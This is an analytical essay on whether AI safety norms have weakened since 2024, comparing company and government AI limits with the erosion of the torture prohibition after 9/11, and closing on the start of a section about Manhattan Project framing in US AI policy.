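# Have security pressures eroded AI safety norms since 2024?

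## AI safety norms at the start of 2024

AI safety norms are shared expectations about what companies and governments should and should not do when they build or use artificial intelligence. By January 2024, many of these norms appeared in company policies, military directives, a presidential order and an international declaration. Some limited what armed forces could do with AI, while others dealt with the danger that very capable systems could cause disasters, whoever was using them.

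Since the start of 2024, several AI developers have dropped written limits on military use. A commission that advises the United States Congress has called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The British and American governments have renamed their AI safety institutes, which they set up to test advanced models, and shifted their focus to security or competitiveness. Some observers see these changes as norm regress, in which an accepted norm is openly challenged, loses support and may stop guiding conduct. Others attribute the changes to commercial motives, consider them sensible corrections, or doubt that there was ever a settled norm to lose. Whether there was one depends on what was in place in January 2024 and how firmly it held.

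### What counts as a norm

The standard definition of a norm comes from the study of international politics. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". A norm applies only to actors with that identity, so a rule for surgeons does not bind their patients. Because it concerns appropriate behavior, a norm also carries what they call "oughtness". Others disapprove of people who break it and praise those who follow it or, where the norm is fully accepted, do not react to them at all.

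That moral element separates a norm from a habit. A company that has always released software updates on Tuesdays can switch to Thursdays without anyone thinking worse of it. Habits can become norms, though. Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, gives the example of a network-management tool that internet engineers came to prefer simply through repeated use.

The state enforces laws. Many laws aim to create norms, but either can exist without the other. Copyright law forbids file sharing that plenty of people see nothing wrong with, and some strong professional standards have no legal force. A company policy is a rule that a firm writes for itself and can delete at any time. Publishing a policy creates a norm only if other people accept that the rule applies to them. Finnemore points out that when the United States condemned commercial cyber espionage, a norm began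 to form only after China, Britain and other large economies had signed on. She reserves the word "principle" for statements of a goal that don't specify who must do what to reach it.

Michelle Jurkovich observes in *What Isn't a Norm* (2019) that scholars now rarely define the term "norm", which may be why its meaning has blurred. In practice, the evidence for a norm is mostly what people say. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that when the United States felt obliged to explain why it kept land mines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised an emerging norm against mines, even though it was not following that norm. They add that norms vary in strength and may hold in one community but not another. Whether a norm existed is therefore a question of degree.

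### Limits on military use

The best-known company limit on AI work resulted from a staff revolt at Google. The company wrote machine-learning software for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, to identify vehicles, buildings and people in drone footage. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Trope) notes that such software could help operators choose targets for strikes. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) dates the letter to April 2018 and reports that dozens of workers resigned the following month. Google kept the contract but decided not to seek another, and on 7 June it published a set of AI principles.

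Seven of these principles set out aims such as avoiding unfair bias. After them came a list of "AI applications we will not pursue", in which Google ruled out:

1. technologies "that cause or are likely to cause overall harm";
2. weapons, along with anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help someone else do so;
3. tools that collect or exploit information for surveillance in breach of international norms;
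4. technologies whose purpose "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

This fell well short of what the letter had asked for. The first item still allowed Google to go ahead where it judged that benefits substantially outweighed risks. The third and fourth depended on norms and laws that others would have to define. In the same post, Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue. Trope reports that over the next three years the company took on work that included spotting corrosion on Navy ships, supporting Air Force aircraft maintenance and supplying part of a large CIA cloud contract.

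Nobody outside Google could enforce the list, but people did hold the company to it. In September 2022 Google workers and Palestinian activists cited the principles against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google replied that the project served everyday needs such as healthcare and education and was "not directed to highly sensitive or classified workloads", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons*. A company that defends itself in those terms has accepted that it owes an explanation, which is the kind of evidence Finnemore and Sikkink look for. (Google removed the list in February 2025.)

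Elsewhere in the industry, Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir, a data-analysis company with a large defence business, sold to the military throughout. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, argued in December 2019 that between the United States and China it was always the ethical choice to work with the American government. At the same event, the head of the Pentagon's technology-scouting unit said that 60 companies had applied to its latest call for an AI project, and that the Maven affair was not typical of Silicon Valley. Both men had an interest in saying so, but 60 applicants suggest that there was no industry-wide taboo on military work.

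OpenAI's rule was blunter than Google's. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policies prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm and named "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"*. It is unclear how much the rule restrained anyone. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell the same outlet whether it would enforce the ban, and some American military personnel appear to have been using ChatGPT-based tools for paperwork anyway. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its software, was a major defence contractor.

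The Department of Defense, which has used the name Department of War since September 2025, adopted its own five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. They require its AI systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governable means that operators can switch off a system that misbehaves. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, cautioned that most current AI offerings were not yet mature enough to comply with the principles.

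Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, is older and more exact. The department first issued it in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The reissued text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Most such weapons need approval twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development. A second review takes place before the weapon enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The reviewers check, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the weapon stays within a set time and area or else stops or requests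 instructions, and that lawyers have examined it.

The Department of Defense's 2023 policy does not ban fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. Its requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not mean that a person must approve every strike. Several classes of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships or uncrewed vehicles against objects rather than people. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had a similar waiver, but it did not cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, although a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews when the services buy or modify weapons.

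The text had already changed slightly before 2024, with some requirements tightened and others loosened. Paul Scharre, now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, led the group that drafted the original. His annotated reading, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023), identifies the unchanged "human judgment" phrase as the most important continuity and lists the new geographic limit and the duty to re-approve substantially modified weapons as tightenings. Other requirements were loosened. Tests once had to "ensure" that a weapon works as intended but now need only "provide sufficient confidence" that it does, and more defensive systems are exempt from review. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, the department's manufacturing technology programme, called the update "a clarification, not a major change", and Scharre's comparison mostly supports that description.

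Campaigners against autonomous weapons never accepted the directive as adequate. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive facilitates the development of these weapons and leaves its key terms ambiguous. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* adds that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

### Promises about dangerous AI in general

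The second group of standards is much younger, and nearly all of it dates from the second half of 2023. In July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, including Palantir, Nvidia and Scale AI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Companies that had never accepted a limit on military sales therefore did make general safety commitments.

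The companies gave up little by making the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). These include testing models for biological, chemical and cyber risks and for the ability to copy themselves, guarding unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, labelling AI-made images and sound, and publishing reports on what a model can and cannot do. None restricts sales to armed forces. The text describes national security as something to protect and gives it as one of the reasons for testing. Commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than any already released. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on the same issues arrived. O'Brien and Miller, reporting on the announcement, noted that it did not settle who would audit the companies or hold them to account. The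 Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could in principle have pursued a company that broke its public commitments.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, had more force. Its best-known provision used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models (Federal Register, 2023). Until the department chose its own criteria, this would cover training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations on a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. Such a cluster would need between eleven and twelve days at full capacity to perform that many operations. Other sections commissioned studies of how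 AI might help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Most of the order, however, consisted of instructions to federal agencies, and any later president could cancel it. Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

Two days after Biden signed, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed on a joint text at a summit in England. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and affirmed that developers bear "a particularly strong responsibility" for these models' safety. The statement about developers names an actor and a duty, so by Finnemore's distinction it is closer to a norm than to a principle. Most of the rest is principle.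 The signatories "resolve", "encourage" and "note", but they set no binding obligations and do not mention military use. The next day a smaller group of governments and companies met to discuss testing models, and the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among them.

Britain and the United States each announced a safety institute around the time of the summit. Neither institute could compel a company to hand over a model or hold back a release.

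The most demanding promise came from a single company, Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, committed it to pause training or delay release if its models became more capable than its safety procedures could handle. The policy dealt with catastrophic risks, which Anthropic (2023) defined as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the policy as one that the company was adopting "unilaterally", and adds that the company would like all frontier developers to do the same. Scholars would call such a company a norm entrepreneur, meaning one that campaigns for others to adopt a norm. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial framework that barred further development of any model it still rated a critical risk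 after safeguards. As of January 2024, neither company had had to stop anything because of its policy, and both have since revised their policies.

### How settled the standards were

| Standard | Adopted by | Age in January 2024 | What enforced it | Who stood outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI principles | Google | 5½ years | Criticism from staff and public | Microsoft, Amazon, Palantir |
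| OpenAI's military ban | OpenAI | Ended on 10 January | OpenAI's own discretion | Microsoft, Amazon, Palantir |
| Pentagon ethical principles | Department of Defense | Nearly 4 years | Internal oversight | Other agencies and states |
| Directive 3000.09 | Department of Defense | 11 years | Two senior reviews, open to waiver | CIA, other agencies and states |
| White House commitments | 15 companies | 4 to 6 months | Publicity | xAI, Mistral, Chinese developers |
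| Executive Order 14110 | US president | 2 months | Legal force until revoked | Developers beyond US jurisdiction |
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | 2 months | Nothing | Russia, most smaller states |
| Safety institutes | Britain, United States | 2 months | No power to compel | Most other governments |
| Pause promises | Anthropic, OpenAI | 4 months; 1 month | The companies themselves | Most other developers |

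Directive 3000.09 has the strongest claim to being an established norm. It had outlasted two changes of president, it assigned duties to named officials, and its central phrase had become the American position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. But it applied to only one department, which it required to review such weapons before building them. Google's pledge comes next. It had stood for more than five years and people used it to criticise the company, though the norm behind it seems to have been shared by only part of the technical workforce and hardly at all by Google's competitors. OpenAI's ban was clearly worded but had little else that would mark it as a norm.

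The 2023 standards had far more adherents but required less of them. This fits the trade-off Finnemore describes between a norm's breadth and its depth. The 29 signatories at Bletchley accepted a text with no binding duties, while only two companies had made the promise to stop training. "Emerging norm", the phrase Finnemore and Sikkink use for the rule against land mines, describes these standards better than "norm".

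All this makes later changes hard to interpret. Apart from the directive, every standard with a known start date was less than six years old, and five of the nine had existed for less than seven months. Three were each held by only one or two companies. When a company deletes a rule that only it ever held, its policy has changed, but a norm has been lost only if other people had come to expect the rule and objected to its removal. Finnemore suggests that failure may be the most common fate of new norms, so a promise that weakens within a year or two of being made may never have become a norm.

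## How a norm regresses: the torture prohibition after 9/11

Political scientists have studied how norms arise far more than how they break down. The idea of norm regress comes from research on one case, the American use of torture on suspected terrorists after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Applying the idea to AI means generalizing from that case, and parts of the case fit the idea badly.

### The life cycle and its reversal

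Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a successful norm into three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation. A norm emerges when norm entrepreneurs, working through some organisation, persuade governments that a practice they take for granted is wrong. For example, Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who had been at the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to convince commanders that captured medical staff were not spoils of war. Much of this work is finding new names for old practices. Opponents of female genital mutilation made little progress while people called it "female circumcision".

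If enough governments adopt a norm, others follow more quickly in a norm cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at roughly a third of all states, though some states matter more than others. A ban on land mines, for example, needs support from countries that make them. Past the tipping point, governments adopt the norm even without pressure at home, because they want to look legitimate, to belong, or to think well of themselves. The first twenty states took from 1848 to 1930 to adopt women's suffrage, and some 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years.

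In the last stage people internalise the norm, in large part through professional training and habit, and stop arguing about it. Few people now debate whether slavery is useful or whether armies may shoot medics. Many norms never reach this stage, and Finnemore and Sikkink say little about what could happen to one that does.

In his thesis *Norm regress*, McKeown (2007) asks how the United States, the most important supporter of the torture prohibition, came to weaken one of the world's strongest norms. In a 2009 journal article based on the thesis, he accuses earlier researchers of a "nice norm bias" because they studied the spread of norms they liked and assumed that the last stage of that spread was permanent.

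McKeown's model starts with an internalised norm, the last stage of the norm life cycle. Norm revisionists inside a powerful state then use argument and policy to try to change how that state understands its obligations. In the torture case, McKeown says, members of the Bush administration presented torture as a necessary tool in the war on terror. If revisionists succeed, the forbidden practice becomes normal, and the public there comes to accept it as useful and justified. McKeown calls the result a crisis of legitimacy, which at first affects the norm only within that country. He thought the rest of the world still believed in the torture ban, but that further torture by liberal states might cause the same crisis internationally.

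Unlike a revisionist, a government that breaks a rule in secret and denies it concedes that the rule is right. Charli Carpenter, on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, quotes McKeown's comparison between the Bush administration and the campaign to ban land mines. The campaigners had turned a security matter into a humanitarian one, and the administration turned a humanitarian matter back into one of security. Carpenter concluded that, if McKeown is right, a government that pretends not to be violating a norm may harm it less than one that claims the right to do so. That was awkward for activists who wanted the Obama administration to clarify its policy on killing terrorism suspects.

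Revisionists may also be sincere. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that nobody who promotes a norm thinks it is bad, and that many people once considered slavery proper. "Regress" therefore describes a rule's loss of support, whether or not the rule deserved that support.

### From the torture memos to the 2015 statute

Before 2001 the ban on torture was about as firm on paper as an international rule can be. *Breaking the Ban?* (Schmidt and Sikkink, 2019) counts 147 countries that had ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights by 2000, and more than 120 that had ratified the United Nations Convention against Torture. Both treaties make the ban non-derogable, meaning that no war or emergency suspends it. The United States helped to draft the convention, ratified it in 1994 and made torture a felony. In 1999, in its first report to the UN committee that oversees the convention,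 it stated that "no exceptional circumstances may be invoked as a justification of torture". Many countries that had ratified the treaties still tortured people, but until 2002 no senior American policymaker had explicitly defended the practice.

The argument that the threat justified looser limits on interrogation appeared within months of the attacks. *But we don't call it 'torture'!* (Birdsall, 2016) quotes a January 2002 draft memo to President Bush by Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel. Gonzales wrote that the new kind of war "renders obsolete Geneva's strict limitations on questioning of enemy prisoners", referring to the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect prisoners in wartime.

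Between August 2002 and September 2003, lawyers in the Justice and Defense departments developed three arguments in what became known as the torture memos. They argued that the Geneva Conventions did not apply to the conflict in Afghanistan. They also redefined torture to exclude the interrogation methods the government preferred. Their most sweeping argument was that the president could override both treaties and statutes and authorise torture itself.

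The redefinition shows how a rule can lose most of its content while its wording stays the same. On 1 August 2002 Jay Bybee, a senior Justice Department lawyer, advised that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as that of organ failure, loss of bodily function or death. Mental suffering counted only if it caused significant harm lasting months or even years. In a second memo, to the CIA's acting general counsel, Bybee applied this test to particular techniques. He accepted that waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning, amounted to a threat of imminent death, but concluded that it wasn't torture so long as it caused no prolonged mental harm.

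The CIA was already running the programme that these memos protected. Schmidt and Sikkink cite estimates that the CIA held at least 119 prisoners from late 2001 to early 2009, with the active help of forty foreign governments and Hong Kong.

Officials continued to condemn torture in public. Bush said in June 2004 that "torture is wrong no matter where it occurs". Birdsall sorts the administration's defences into three kinds of denial, using a scheme by the sociologist Stanley Cohen. Officials first blamed abuses on a few "bad apples". As evidence mounted that the abuse was systematic, they turned to euphemisms such as "enhanced interrogation". Finally, they argued that exceptional circumstances had made the methods necessary. In early 2006 the government set up a group of experts to travel abroad and defend its detention policies. That September, Bush acknowledged that the secret prisons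 existed.

Resistance began inside the government. After objections from within and outside the administration, the Justice Department withdrew the memos in 2004 and replaced them with ones closer to international law, but the abuse continued in secret prisons until late 2007. In 2005, Congress passed the Detainee Treatment Act, which prohibited cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of prisoners in American custody and restricted military interrogators to the methods in the army's field manual. Schmidt and Sikkink stress that the act also gave officials immunity for past torture, in a clause the administration had demanded.

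Public opinion moved in the opposite direction from the law. *'Everybody Breaks Eventually'*, a student thesis on the television series *24*, in which the hero regularly tortures suspects, reports that 60% of Americans opposed torture in interrogation immediately after the attacks. A decade later, a majority supported using it on terrorism suspects. Schmidt and Sikkink describe the same shift, along with more favourable portrayals of torture in popular culture. These figures are consistent with McKeown's account of normalisation, but two measurements ten years apart don't show when or why opinion changed. By the second, a president who opposed torture had been in office for more than two years.

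Barack Obama issued an executive order as soon as he took office in January 2009. According to Ip's *Two Narratives of Torture*, it required American officials to treat all detainees humanely and the CIA to close its detention sites. Obama also rescinded the key legal memos. A successor could have cancelled the order, so Congress wrote its central limit into law. The defence authorisation act that Obama signed in November 2015 restricts interrogators from every agency to the techniques in the army's field manual.

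These measures faced a test almost immediately. Donald Trump campaigned in 2016 on a promise to bring back waterboarding and much worse, and after his election the administration drafted an order to restore Bush-era policies. It had not carried out any such policy by the time Schmidt and Sikkink wrote. They credit much of this to the armed forces and the foreign policy establishment, including James Mattis, the defense secretary. But in 2018 Trump appointed Gina Haspel, who had overseen torture at secret prisons, to run the CIA. The Obama administration had not tried to hold anyone accountable for such conduct.

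### What happened to the norm abroad

Schmidt and Sikkink asked whether American conduct had weakened the norm in other countries. They judged its robustness on four dimensions that Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann proposed.

| Dimension | What it measures | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance | Belief that the rule is legitimate | Ratifications, opt-outs and objections under three torture treaties | No global decline |
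| Third-party reactions | Whether others condemn or punish violations | Leaked American diplomatic cables | Allies objected; some abusive governments used the United States as an excuse |
| Compliance | How much states actually torture | Scores for 202 countries, 1981 to 2011 | Flat worldwide since 2000; worse among active partners of the CIA |
| Implementation | Whether laws, monitors and courts apply the rule | Inspection bodies, access for UN investigators, prosecutions | Continued growth |

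The evidence on concordance is reassuring overall, but in detail it shows states trying harder both to loosen the rule and to stop one another from loosening it. No state withdrew from any of the three treaties. But of the roughly 40 countries that joined the Convention against Torture after 2000, ten refused to accept some of the powers of its oversight committee, a higher share than before. Over the same period, 26 countries formally objected to reservations that seemed to undermine the convention, whereas there had been few such objections earlier.

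To study reactions to the violations, Schmidt and Sikkink started from 251,287 diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks published in 2010 and 2011. Diplomats tend to be franker in private than in public, so the cables are good evidence of what governments believed. But they include nothing classified top secret, and more come from some countries than others. In the cables, the closest American allies reject the Bush administration's position, at first individually and later together.

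Dutch worries that prisoners might end up at Guantánamo Bay delayed a troop deployment to Afghanistan for nearly two and a half years. The Netherlands, Britain, Canada and Denmark later signed their own agreements with the Afghan government to guarantee access to the prisoners they handed over. Much of this caution came from fear of breaking the law. An Irish official warned in 2004 that Ireland might itself be violating the torture convention if a plane carrying prisoners stopped at Shannon airport. In 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans, in their absence, over the kidnapping of a man in Milan, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled against Macedonia, Poland and other states that had helped the CIA.

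Governments with worse records used the American example to deflect criticism or justify their own conduct. At the United Nations in 2007, China, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Cuba all argued that the United States had no standing to criticise them. This accusation of hypocrisy only works if the rule still holds. Others borrowed the American justification. A European Union official complained that Sudan had adopted the American concept of "illegal combatants". When an American diplomat challenged the speaker of the Gambian parliament about abuses after an alleged coup attempt, the speaker answered that the world had changed since 9/11 and compared his country's policies to Guantánamo.

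To measure compliance, Schmidt and Sikkink used a dataset that scores each country's torture from 0 to 2 every year, based on reports by Amnesty International and the State Department. They reversed the scale so that higher scores mean more abuse. Most of the rise in the world average came between 1981 and 1990, when the United States was not challenging the norm, and the average has been roughly flat since 2000. They then compared the forty governments that had actively helped the CIA, by seizing people, hosting a secret prison or torturing on its behalf, with all the others. The two groups did not differ by a statistically significant amount before 2001, but afterwards torture rose among the CIA's partners relative to the other countries.

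Schmidt and Sikkink doubt that increased reporting on newly exposed partners explains part of that gap. A European inquiry in 2007 had exposed European governments, but apart from Romania, the jump in scores in 2006 and 2007 came from countries outside Europe, such as Algeria, Yemen and Malaysia. They think it more likely that partners took working with the United States as permission for such abuses. Their companion study found no such worsening among democratic partners.

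The comparison is good evidence that something went wrong in the partner countries, but the CIA did not choose its partners at random. A government that joined a campaign against terrorism may have faced a growing insurgency of its own and might have tortured more anyway. Schmidt and Sikkink mention several causes for the deterioration in Syria. Their most secure finding is that the norm held in countries whose officials expected that courts or voters might hold them responsible.

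### Whether the norm died

McKeown wrote of the "slow death" of the torture norm, and much of the later literature disputes that phrase. Carpenter objected early on that he relied too heavily on the apathy of the American public. She argued that the norm exists among states, so other states' reactions matter most, and he had no good measure of them. Keating (2014), in *Contesting the International Illegitimacy of Torture*, examined those reactions and concluded that the Bush administration had failed to win acceptance for its position. The cables Schmidt and Sikkink studied support his conclusion.

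Others go further and argue that the affair strengthened the norm. Birdsall argues that the memos and the opposition to them clarified the absolute ban by forcing everyone to spell out what torture is. *Strengthening the norm against torture* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion by process tracing, a method that weighs each piece of evidence by how well it fits rival explanations. In "Why norms rarely die" (2022), Sarah Percy and Wayne Sandholtz extend the argument beyond torture and cite the widespread pushback against the United States as a reason to reject McKeown's verdict.

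In *From Norm Violations to Norm Development*, Lesch (2023) argues that a violation strengthens a rule only if someone with authority examines the conduct, decides that it broke the rule, and records the decision in a form that guides later cases. In the 1960s and 1970s, European human rights bodies found that Greece and the United Kingdom had violated the ban on torture, and their definition of torture shaped the UN convention of 1984. The UN Committee against Torture later ruled against interrogation methods used by Israel and the United States, and in 2008 it issued a general comment reaffirming that the ban has no exceptions. Lesch concludes that these institutions influenced the norm more than did the powerful states that contested it.

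Blakeley and Price (2024), in *Regime of torture*, dispute that the norm recovered. In their view, scholars have treated the CIA programme as an aberration and its closure as proof of recovery, while the United States still holds some of the programme's victims at Guantánamo Bay. They argue that indefinite detention, continuing abuse, denial of healthcare and unfair military trials amount to torture that never stopped. They also point out that the convention obliges states to prosecute torturers and rehabilitate victims. That obligation applies even if "torture" is too strong a word for present conditions at Guantánamo, so if enforcement is part of the norm, the United States has restored only some of it.

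*How Norms Die* (Kutz 2014) examines why the norm gave way inside the United States. Kutz argues that limits on the use of force are safest with professional groups such as military officers, who are somewhat insulated from politics and expect to act consistently over time. Democracies are good at creating such limits because they respond to moral campaigns, but this responsiveness also makes the limits fragile, since a frightened public and leaders who invoke the national interest can overrule the professionals. Kutz adds that a norm can lie dormant and return, and that Obama arguably revived this one in 2009.

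*How Norms Die: A Response* (2014), a critical reply in the journal that published Kutz, argues that if the norm lasted only until a serious threat arrived, it was never very strong. In its account, nobody before 2001 had thought torture necessary, so banning it required no sacrifice. On this view, reciprocity keeps such norms in place. States restrain themselves when they expect peace to return and the enemy to show the same restraint, and they abandon that restraint when they believe they are fighting for survival or when the enemy ignores the rules.

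The point about untested norms is hard to rebut, but reciprocity explains less of what followed. The Dutch government, worried about voters at home, delayed its deployment over the treatment of captured Taliban and al-Qaeda members, even though those groups were very unlikely to treat Dutch prisoners well in return.

García Iommi (2019), in *Norm internalisation revisited*, revises the model in a way that makes these findings less contradictory. She keeps Finnemore and Sikkink's stages but drops their assumption that people obey an internalised norm almost automatically. In her version, an internalised norm has formal validity, social recognition and cultural acceptance among those it affects. Those people still argue about how it applies, so in her view argument alone does not show that a norm is failing. She also adds a fourth stage, regression, which a norm may enter because it becomes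 obsolete, changes or gives way to another.

Much of the disagreement arises because McKeown and Kutz describe changes in policy and opinion in one country, while Keating, Lesch, and Percy and Sandholtz are concerned mainly with the international rule. A norm can stop constraining the government that once championed it and still survive elsewhere, which is close to what Schmidt and Sikkink found.

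### Five questions to ask of a claimed regress

The torture case suggests five questions that separate norm regress from an ordinary change of policy:

1. Was there an established norm?
2. Was a security threat the reason given?
3. Was the challenge open?
4. Did the change spread?
5. Was it entrenched against resistance?

A written rule is weak evidence that a norm is established. Stronger evidence is that outsiders expect the organisation to follow the rule, that the organisation makes excuses when it breaks the rule, or that the rule has survived when breaking it would have been profitable. It counts against an established norm if only the rule's author ever treated it as binding, or if nobody has yet been tempted to break it. A company with no military customers gives up little by promising to refuse weapons work, much as a country that saw no use for torture gave up little by banning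 it. As of January 2024, most AI safety norms were still emerging.

A threat's role in a decision is easiest to establish from documents written at the time. Gonzales cited the new kind of war in January 2002, before the main torture memos were written. An announcement in which a developer or government says it can no longer keep an old limit because of a foreign rival is similar evidence. A security argument is weaker evidence if it first appears after critics complain, or if the change was already under way for other reasons.

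Profit is the most obvious rival explanation, and the hardest to exclude, because a company that sells to the military can cite national security and make money from the same decision. Changes that closely follow contracts, or that also loosen rules unrelated to security, suggest a commercial motive. Profit poorly explains why a company would give up revenue to keep a limit, or drop one with no sale in prospect. Even if the motive is money, once customers, staff and competitors accept "the threat requires it" as an excuse, the next company can use it too.

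Departures from a norm vary in how open they are. The least open is a secret breach that the offender denies, and the most open is a public argument that the old rule was wrong or is outdated. Deleting a sentence without comment falls somewhere in between, as does keeping the sentence but changing what its words mean.

The torture case is hard to place on that scale. Ip writes that the Bush administration openly sanctioned torture and coercion at its highest levels. Birdsall thinks the administration accepted the norm and contested only its meaning. Schmidt and Sikkink call the policy "covert validity contestation" because officials publicly claimed to obey the rule while secretly attacking its core, the principle that there are no exceptions. Strictly requiring openness would exclude the case from which the idea of norm regress comes. A fairer test is whether someone made an argument against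 the rule that others could adopt, and when that argument became public.

A change in norms spreads when one organisation's change influences others, which several organisations changing their rules in the same year does not establish. The strongest evidence would be a second company or government citing the first one's change, adopting its wording or reversing a position it had recently defended. Spread would be less likely if others reaffirmed their limits, as several European states did on torture, or if each had its own reason to change. A common cause can also look like influence. If a large customer demands the same contract terms from every supplier, they may all accept in the same month without influencing one another.

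A change to a norm is entrenched when people write it into statutes, contracts or procurement rules and it outlasts lawsuits, staff protests and elections. A court ruling, a new law or a successor's order that restores the old limit is evidence against entrenchment. By that standard, the torture policy largely failed to become entrenched, since its opponents restored the legal prohibition in steps between 2004 and 2015. The change in public opinion and the lack of accountability for the people responsible lasted longer.

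A change of government could also explain why a norm erodes, since new presidents routinely cancel their predecessors' policies. One way to check is to follow a norm across administrations, as *Human Rights and National Security Post 9/11* (Schofer, 2022) does for torture and privacy under Bush and Obama, using official language and opinion data. This check is more limited for AI because the presidency has changed hands only once since the start of 2024, in January 2025. Still, the new administration cannot have caused anything that happened before then, such as the end of OpenAI's military ban.

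Another possibility is that the old rule was too broad. OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare" uses could, read literally, have covered a soldier's paperwork. An honest correction names the harmless uses that the old wording blocked, keeps the core prohibition and, ideally, satisfies the people who cared about the rule. The way to check is to compare what the old text forbade with what the new one permits, as Scharre did with the two versions of the Pentagon's directive. The label that officials give a change is not good evidence, because Bybee also offered to clarify what a prohibition meant, and his clarification allowed waterboarding.

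### Where the comparison is weak

Governments banned torture by treaty, without exceptions, and most lawyers regard the ban as one that states cannot set aside by agreement. The limits on military AI in January 2024, by contrast, were recent, mostly voluntary and full of exemptions. Finnemore and Sikkink report that clear, specific norms that have survived earlier challenges tend to be the most effective, and that rules protecting innocent people from bodily harm are especially likely to gain acceptance across cultures. A pledge not to build weapons has some of that appeal, but a pledge to pause training once a model reaches some level of capability has much less, because the harm is further off and harder to picture.

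Courts and committees did much to help the torture ban recover. They gave officials in Europe a personal reason to refuse cooperation, and their rulings on violations set precedents. Company AI policies had nothing comparable, since no court was responsible for deciding whether a new usage policy broke the commitments in the old one. If Lesch is right about how norms recover, a weakened AI norm would lack the institutions that helped the torture ban.

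Some limits on AI also differ from the torture prohibition because they rest on the technology's unreliability. Better systems could make those limits unnecessary without anyone's standards changing, whereas more skilled interrogators would not make torture more acceptable. This argument about reliability doesn't extend to AI limits that people defend on moral grounds, such as a refusal to build anything whose purpose is to injure people.

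Kutz limits his theory of norm regress to norms about the state's use of force, and the evidence from torture does not support extending it to a company's terms of service. The AI rules were also weaker than the torture prohibition to begin with, so their disappearance would be weaker evidence of regress.

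## The Manhattan Project comparison in United States AI policy

In 2002 Alberto Gonzales argued that a new kind of war had made the old limits on interrogation obsolete. Americans who argue against limits on AI usually name China as the threat, and they often invoke the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the first atomic bombs. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Whoever first builds AGI, or the superintelligence (AI far smarter than people) that might soon follow it, will gain a decisive military advantage.
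2. China is able to build it.
3. China will not hold back, and no treaty could make it do so.
4. If the United States slows down, it only changes who wins.

Anyone who accepts all four steps will see a safety rule that causes delay as a danger in itself. Gonzales wrote after the attacks of 2001, but nobody has yet lost a race to AGI, so the argument depends on forecasts, especially of what China will do.

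### From an essay to an official recommendation

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, made the full argument in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published on 4 June 2024. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he uses the 1991 Gulf War to show the military value of a technological lead. He puts the American-led coalition 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and suffered 292 deaths, compared with at least 20,000 on the Iraqi side. He argues that superintelligent systems doing weapons research could make decades of progress in a few years, so a lead of one to three years might be just as decisive. He thinks such a lead would probably let a country destroy an enemy's nuclear forces.

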